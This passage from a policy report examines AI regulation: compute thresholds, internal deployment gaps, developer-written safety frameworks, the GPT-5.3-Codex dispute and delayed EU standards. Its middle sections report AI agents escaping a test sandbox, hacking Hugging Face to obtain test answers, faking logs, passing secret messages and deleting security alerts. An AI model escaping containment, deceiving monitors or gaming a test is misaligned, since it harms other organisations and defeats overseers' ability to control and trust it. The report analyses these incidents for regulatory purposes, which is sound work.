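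### Has a developer designed around a threshold?

Pistillo and Villalobos describe the loopholes they identify as potential and report no case of a developer using one to avoid a law. Curl writes that developers "could" bypass SB 53 through distillation, but names no company that has done so.

Casper and colleagues describe the closest thing to a real example. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that V3 had learned from. A narrow count like this can make a capable model look cheap. But Casper and colleagues do not connect the figure to any legal duty, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek avoided one.

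Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use all four techniques. Small student models are cheaper to run and answer faster, expansion saves money on training, and using more compute at inference improves results without a new training run. Developers would use these methods even if no threshold existed, so the methods' popularity is not evidence that developers are trying to avoid it.

Evidence of avoidance would have to be something efficiency cannot explain, as Ford's contract to discard every rear seat was. A developer might write in an internal plan that it set its compute budget just under 10^26 because of the law. It might stop a training run just short of the threshold while the model was still improving, or split a project between two companies even though doing so was more expensive.

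Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures reported by developers. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or to find undisclosed training runs.

The European Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. The provider must document its method and assumptions, which makes a deliberately low estimate riskier.

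Companies near a threshold are probably the most tempted to stay below it. A large developer whose main model is far above 10^26 needs a safety framework anyway, so keeping a student model below the threshold saves it little more than writing a transparency report. A company planning its first model at 1.1 × 10^26 could avoid the state laws altogether by cutting the training run by a tenth. This is a prediction from incentives, which may be weak because the states' penalties are small and the company could lose customers if its model is less capable.

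### Why keep an imperfect filter?

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they save regulators a lot of work by giving them a short list of models to examine more closely. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, while only about 20 known models appeared to exceed 10^25 operations, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. No regulator could test a million models for dangerous capabilities.

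Developers can also estimate compute before they train a model, when they cannot yet test its capabilities. The European Commission adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

In his 2024 veto message for SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

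Ansari's *Beyond Training* treats thresholds as a useful first screen that is not sufficient on its own. The EU's rules partly reflect this view. A model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models counts as a systemic-risk model regardless of its compute, and the Commission can designate models itself. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it is not that capable, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

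A weakness of this safeguard is that the Commission may have to find out for itself how capable a distilled model is if the model stays below 10^25. Under the current rules, a provider normally has to notify the Commission only when its model crosses the compute threshold, though a separate rule covers companies that modify another provider's model.

The states have no such second step. Even if tests showed that the student in the worked example was as dangerous as its teacher, it would not qualify as a frontier model unless the teacher's training counted toward the threshold. Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology may need to count that training. The department could recommend this in its yearly review of the definitions. SB 53 also requires the department to consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can apply it before training, and whether outsiders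 can verify the result. A definition that counted the teacher's training would do worse on all three when the teacher belongs to another company.

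## Do the rules reach models that have not been released?

The rules only partly reach unreleased models. A developer that sells a small student model may keep the large teacher model for its own staff, and most public duties in these laws begin only when outsiders get access to a model. The state laws add some confidential duties for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company. EU law may also cover internal deployment, but the wording is untested.

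Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why it matters whether rules cover unreleased models. Developers often give their staff versions of a model that comply with any request. They may also let an internal model read private code, start training runs or direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Developers also use internal models to help build the next generation, so decisions made in private affect the models the public gets later.

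Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the EU, California and New York rules and in a proposed US federal law. It is often unclear whether they cover a company's internal use of a model, the required checks do not keep up with models that change constantly, and regulators cannot see what companies run in private.

### When does internal use count?

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system differently from the model inside it. A company has duties for a system once it puts the system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". But for general-purpose models, the Act's scope clause mentions only "placing on the market", so a model used only internally would seem to fall outside the Act's rules for such models.

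Recital 97 partly closes this gap. If a provider builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Using a model internally usually means connecting it to tools and company infrastructure, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most working internal models.

They may be too confident. The same recital says that the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but also that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer and the European Commission could each quote the recital in good faith for opposite positions, and a recital only helps courts interpret a law.

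The Act also has two research exemptions. The first exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Kwon and Casper read it narrowly, as covering models that researchers build to study safety, for example, but not the use of AI to speed up commercial development. The second exempts research, testing and development before a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. It is harder to apply because engineers can use a model to help write code while they are still testing it, so the model is both in development and in use.

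California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. California's text, as AGORA reproduces it, excludes third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its staff and outside testers use.

In both states, large developers' safety frameworks must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The frameworks must also cover how developers review their risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". If ten engineers run a model all day, or 10,000 employees use it once a week, a developer could plausibly say that the use is extensive or that it isn't.

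### Models that change between checks

Developers usually release models in distinct versions because customers want stability, but they can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses an internal model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, yet the developer could treat each change as too small to matter.

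The quarterly summaries that California and New York require would reach the state at about that time. But they come without the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so how much the state learns depends on how often and how thoroughly the developer assesses its models.

The EU's Code of Practice requires new assessments after certain events as well as on set dates. A provider must update its report to the AI Office if a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gains tools or uses more compute at inference. This suits internal models better than a fixed timetable would, but the provider still decides what is material.

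### What regulators can see

When a model is public, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists investigate it. Internal models produce little such evidence, so a regulator may not know that one exists. Even if it does, it needs to know the model's training compute and use to establish that a law applies, but it often cannot demand that information until it has established that the law applies.

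The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, shows how hard it is to regulate unreleased models. The Department of Energy could request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but only if it knew which developers to ask. The bill's ban on unapproved deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the law for years with a powerful internal model before anyone noticed.

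New York will learn from ownership statements which large developers it should watch, but not which models they run. California has no such register. In the EU, providers must submit detailed model reports when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mostly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

Employees may be the best source of information about unreleased models. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act. Even in California, an employee has to recognise a problem and accept the risk to their career of reporting it.

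Little of what California receives becomes public. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, with only anonymised and aggregated information.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report any critical safety incident involving their frontier models, whether or not those models have been released. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether internal use was involved. The law limits this duty through its definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts in the text published by AGORA.

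One part covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". It would not apply if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt.

Another covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Under the law, such a risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

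"Property" includes intangible property, so damage to data could count. A fall in a company's share price does not count, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The law also excludes risks from publicly available information, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. On the most natural reading, a developer has nothing to report under this part until the deaths, injuries or damage have occurred.

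One injured person is enough to meet the part on loss of control, which covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but financial damage alone is not. If a model outside its developer's control took $900 million from bank accounts without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer.

Deception is the only part that requires no harm. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for evaluations makes sense because safety researchers often try to provoke deception, so it isn't an accident when they succeed.

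### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to find the answers to the test.

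According to California's later complaint, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted around two and a half days (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release.

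OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. But fifteen state attorneys general, in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), say that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause only after Hugging Face had detected the break-in and told the FBI.

### Did OpenAI have a duty to report it?

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave two reasons. The incident had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and the law excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

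The point about harm is correct for three of the four parts. The models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is behavior that the definition of catastrophic risk describes. But there are no known deaths, injuries or losses close to $1 billion.

The point about evaluations is much weaker, because the exception for them probably does not apply. It appears only in the part on deception and covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED itself reported that the company told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

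That leaves the other conditions of the deception clause, assuming that the models exceed the compute threshold.

| Condition | Evidence that the incident met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | The models escaped mainly by exploiting a software flaw, which may not count as deception |
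| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents escaped the test environment, and false logs make monitoring harder | The agents may have faked the logs for another reason, such as passing the test |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test measured hacking ability | OpenAI had switched off safeguards, so some misconduct was to be expected |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called the incident unprecedented | The models pursued a narrow goal and did limited damage |

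The last condition is the hardest to judge, because the law does not set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. One could argue that models able to break into another company unprompted have shown exactly the danger the legislature feared, or that stealing test answers is too different from killing 50 people to show it.

Mission Local attributes the finding about faked logs to an independent report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which came out in late August. Snow spoke more than two weeks before that and may not have known about the faked logs. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so OpenAI's duty to report would depend on what it knew and when. The state's reading is plausible, but the law's text leaves more room for a duty to report than the coverage suggested.

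New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, will not settle the question because it uses California's definitions. Its shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet those definitions. The EU's Code looks broader. According to Kwon and Casper, companies that sign it must report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. For a model covered by the EU's AI Act, a break-in like the one in July would probably qualify.

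### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The suit makes two claims, both under general law. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers companies, public bodies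 and people online more than it benefits society.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK cautions that these self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one of the complaint's more serious examples, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

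California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would together owe 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. This is less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court also counted individual misleading statements.

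The other remedies probably matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and the court to order safer testing. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that the suit could also force a fuller account of what happened.

OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has identified. OpenAI points to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems broke into places they should not have.

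The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta alleges in the complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not stonewalled. The court has not ruled on any of this yet.

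### Was the gap exploited or only exposed?

The Hugging Face incident exposed the gap. OpenAI told the public far more than SB 53 would have required, since companies report even covered incidents to the state in confidence. OpenAI had some reason to disclose the incident, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. Still, a company trying to exploit the gap would probably not have published an account of its own failure. In August, OpenAI also asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

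OpenAI's record on other incidents is less reassuring. In early September, outside researchers revealed that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters found that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

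OpenAI also limited the independent review of the July attack. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, according to Mission Local.

Staying silent about these incidents spared OpenAI scrutiny. It also worked against one purpose of SB 53, which is for the government to learn promptly about emerging risks. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI kept quiet because it had concluded that the law did not require a report. Its staff may have missed an incident's importance or been unsure how to classify it. An internal memo weighing the statutory definition against the benefits of secrecy would be much stronger evidence, and the lawsuit could reveal one if it exists.

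In mid-September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That should make the company less likely to stay silent about incidents, but it can change its own policy, which it could not do with a law.

### The case for narrow reporting duties

California intended the reporting duty to be narrow. A statement quoted in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 described it as covering "certain, carefully defined critical safety incidents". After the Hugging Face attack, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

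There are good reasons for this. Developers test models to find dangerous behaviour, and in a busy laboratory agents may exceed their instructions many times a day. If developers had to report every case, officials could miss a serious warning among thousands of trivial ones. A small state office would also have to protect a large collection of sensitive details about how models evade controls.

Broad duties could also discourage testing. In their August letter, the fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations of advanced hacking until it could show it ran them responsibly. Their concern was understandable, but a developer that expects such a response to each report has a reason to run fewer tests or look less closely at the results. The public would then know less about what the models can do.

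These arguments support a short list of reportable incidents, but the list doesn't have to be limited to incidents that cause deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A break-in at another organisation is a clear event, should be rare, and concerns people outside the laboratory. If developers had to report such break-ins, the rule would cover the Hugging Face attack without making them report routine test failures.

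A low threshold for harm also matters if the purpose is early warning. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies' models met the law's danger thresholds when it passed. The legislature was preparing for future disasters, but the state cannot learn from earlier near misses if it hears only about disasters.

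## What happens when developers write the commitments they are held to?

Developers gain a reason to promise less, because a law that enforces a company's own promises can punish it only for breaking promises it made. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead the public about whether it does. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them.

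A precise promise is riskier for a developer to make than a vague one, because a breach is easier to prove. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards. One had promised not to release a model until outside testers had spent 1,000 hours failing to break its safeguards, and the other had promised "appropriate" safeguards. The state can count testing hours to show that the first developer broke its promise. To show that the second did, it must prove that the safeguards were not appropriate, and experts may disagree about that.

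SB 53 also lets a developer change its promises at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. No official has to approve the change, and it can take effect before the public learns of it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published a safety report on its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

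OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table with a row for each capability level and separate columns for the risk it creates and the safeguards required. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment, which are measures to stop a model from causing harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The column requires these protections "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition.

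The risk column describes how a model that can bypass OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's oversight "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. The group said OpenAI had therefore broken a commitment that SB 53 made legally binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law required so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

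OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when High cyber capability was accompanied by long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The system card had made the same point, admitting that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promising to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

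### Who had the better reading?

The text favours the Midas Project. An appendix to the framework lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. On that reading, OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing with test results that the model lacks autonomy, but it can't skip the requirement for that reason. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) also treated cyber capability as the trigger for these safeguards when the framework came out, ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer.

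OpenAI's reading still has some support. Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how the risk could plausibly arise in a given deployment. If the risk arises only when a model can act alone for a long time, safeguards against it make little sense for a model without that ability.

The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy is weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of this capability and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The results in the system card are mixed. In one exercise the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts. US government testers saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one suite from Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

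OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only after they happened, would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. So if the safeguards were required, this part of them fell short by OpenAI's own account.

None of this proves that OpenAI wrote or read the sentence in bad faith. SB 53 would have let it amend the framework before the release and publish its reasons, with almost no effort. Its failure to do so suggests an oversight more than a plan. Even so, OpenAI stood to benefit from its own unclear drafting. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks.

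The claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 in February remains an allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not settle the matter, because both of its claims rest on general law. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face attack also relied on consumer protection and data privacy statutes rather than SB 53, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

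### A second framework, written for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is now the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and includes practices that OpenAI's announcement says "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

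The two documents describe dangerous cyber capabilities in nearly the same words but attach different consequences to them.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "High": named safeguards against misuse, misalignment and theft | "Tier 2": appropriate mitigations, with none named for this tier |
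| Model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Tier 3": no deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
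| Manipulation of public opinion | Outside the framework | Covered, but the approach is "exploratory" |

The Midas Project's February argument would be harder to make under the newer document, which has no sentence requiring misalignment safeguards at a particular cyber tier. The state could still point out that OpenAI describes the two frameworks as together setting out its practices, but it would then have to persuade a court that the more demanding framework is also binding.

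OpenAI has a reasonable case for separating its voluntary commitments from its legal ones. If every ambitious sentence in a voluntary document could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would advise deleting those sentences. A separate legal document lets OpenAI keep them. The legal document is also broader in some respects, because the laws set a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI had chosen for itself. But as one would expect given the incentive to avoid fines, the commitments that the state can most easily enforce are the vaguer ones.

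### What counts as "Critical"?

The argument over OpenAI's wording returned in July 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that Calvin and Johnston both thought the models had reached the Critical level. Johnston added that the attack had lasted for days, so OpenAI could no longer claim that its models lacked long-range autonomy.

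But Johnston conceded that the definition left room for dispute. One way for a model to meet the definition is to find working exploits "of all severity levels", but the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition.

In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. By then it had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter security. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

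Whether this fulfilled OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" depends on when the halt was supposed to end. Under the framework, the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by finishing a document. The company did much more than that in August, at considerable cost, but its framework would not clearly have required it to.

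OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Which commitments have developers weakened?

In the most important change, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the index's grades are the averaged opinions of seven experts, but anyone can check the claim about pledges by comparing successive versions of the companies' published frameworks.

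Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Another judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. All four companies scored between B- and C- for their frameworks, with Anthropic scoring highest.

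OpenAI's April 2025 revision is an example of a conditional commitment. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

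OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the danger to everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is a serious argument, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one without making anybody safer. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions slow that process, though OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

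The same revision removed persuasion from the list of risks that OpenAI tracks most closely, because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI also moved long-range autonomy to a lower category for risks that need more research, explaining that it did not yet understand the threat well enough to track it fully. Ten months later, the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute depended on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI still had no firm threshold for that capability.

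Some revisions strengthened the frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 version added protections against misaligned models used inside the company, which Stein-Perlman considered much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding coverage of misalignment and internal deployment, and Anthropic with commitments to outside audits. Its reviewers complained more about the lack of measurable thresholds and of anyone with clear authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive or a delegate can make the final decision without the safety advisory group, although the board may reverse it.

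Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also said they would support a pause in frontier development, but only if many companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. The proposals do not define what would trigger the pause or who would judge compliance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that voluntary commitments were eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

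### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers less freedom over what their commitments cover. It names risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, including harmful manipulation. This is probably why OpenAI's legal framework covers manipulation, which is very close to the persuasion risk OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

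A company that refuses to sign the Code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. In the first year, refusing had few consequences because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026.

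Whether a company has signed the Code is a poor guide to what it tells the public. By June 2026, Mistral had signed the whole Code but had not published a safety framework, and the institute's panel gave it an F in that category. Meta, which had refused to sign, had published a framework that earned a C-. Mistral may still have kept its commitments, because the Code requires signatories to send their full framework to the AI Office but requires only limited publication.

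### Do self-written rules adapt faster?

Company practice can change faster than a statute. Within four weeks of disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and expanded its monitoring of models in training. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It expected staff to pause any activity that raised a top-priority alert unless they could dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

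But the speed came from an emergency, and OpenAI presented the new measures as going beyond its existing framework. The written commitments changed more slowly. OpenAI promised clearer wording in February and was still rewriting the document six months later. A company can also use the same freedom to weaken a rule quickly, as happened with the pause pledges.

Self-written frameworks do produce evidence lawmakers can use. Developers borrow from one another. OpenAI says it modelled its safeguards reports on Anthropic's policy and drew some of its criteria for choosing risks from Meta's. Lawmakers can see which of these ideas survive in practice. Published commitments also let outsiders find failures to meet them. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI only because the company had published both the commitment and an unusually frank account of its own tests.

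That evidence is still only what the company chooses to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". SB 53 may also make companies less frank. OpenAI's critics got their best evidence from its admissions about ambiguous wording and missing tests, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to leave such admissions out of its next report.

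## How do missing standards become grounds for delay?

A legislature that does not want companies to write their own rules can refer them to a technical standard. But the standard has to exist when the duty begins. If it is late, companies can argue that nobody has told them what compliance means, and lawmakers may postpone the duty. After such a delay, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026, days before the first of them would have applied.

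High-risk systems are AI tools used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and policing, or as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A frontier developer has these duties if it sells such a system, not just because it trains a large model. The separate duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, even though they have no harmonised standard either.

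### How a European standard gains legal force

The European Commission starts the process by sending a request to CEN and CENELEC, which bring together Europe's national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from companies, universities, consumer groups and trade unions, and join through their national organisation. The Commission says its officials attend the meetings but do not draft.

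A finished draft goes to public enquiry, when interested parties in the member countries can comment. The national organisations then normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The published standard gains special legal status only after the Commission checks that it matches the AI Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the Act requires the software to be suitably accurate. If a cited standard sets out how to test accuracy, the company can follow it, and a regulator who objects must prove that the software breaks the law anyway. Without a standard, the company has to choose its own tests and persuade the regulator that they were good enough, and regulators in two countries might disagree. The duty is the same either way, because standards are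 voluntary and a company may comply by other means.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, fourteen months before the final AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the drafters began writing standards for a law that was still changing. Their deadline was April 2025, according to the standards bodies' timeline in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). That month, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the work would probably run into 2026.

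In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. Even if the committee had met this deadline, the Commission would have had no time to assess the standards, and companies no time to apply them. By September 2025, the standards bodies expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026.

CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft with a positive result in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

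In December 2025, the committee was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission had found that the cybersecurity draft was not good enough to become a harmonised standard, so its drafters were rewriting it.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert). It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its compliance work. Accuracy, cybersecurity and other matters need separate standards.

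### The Digital Omnibus

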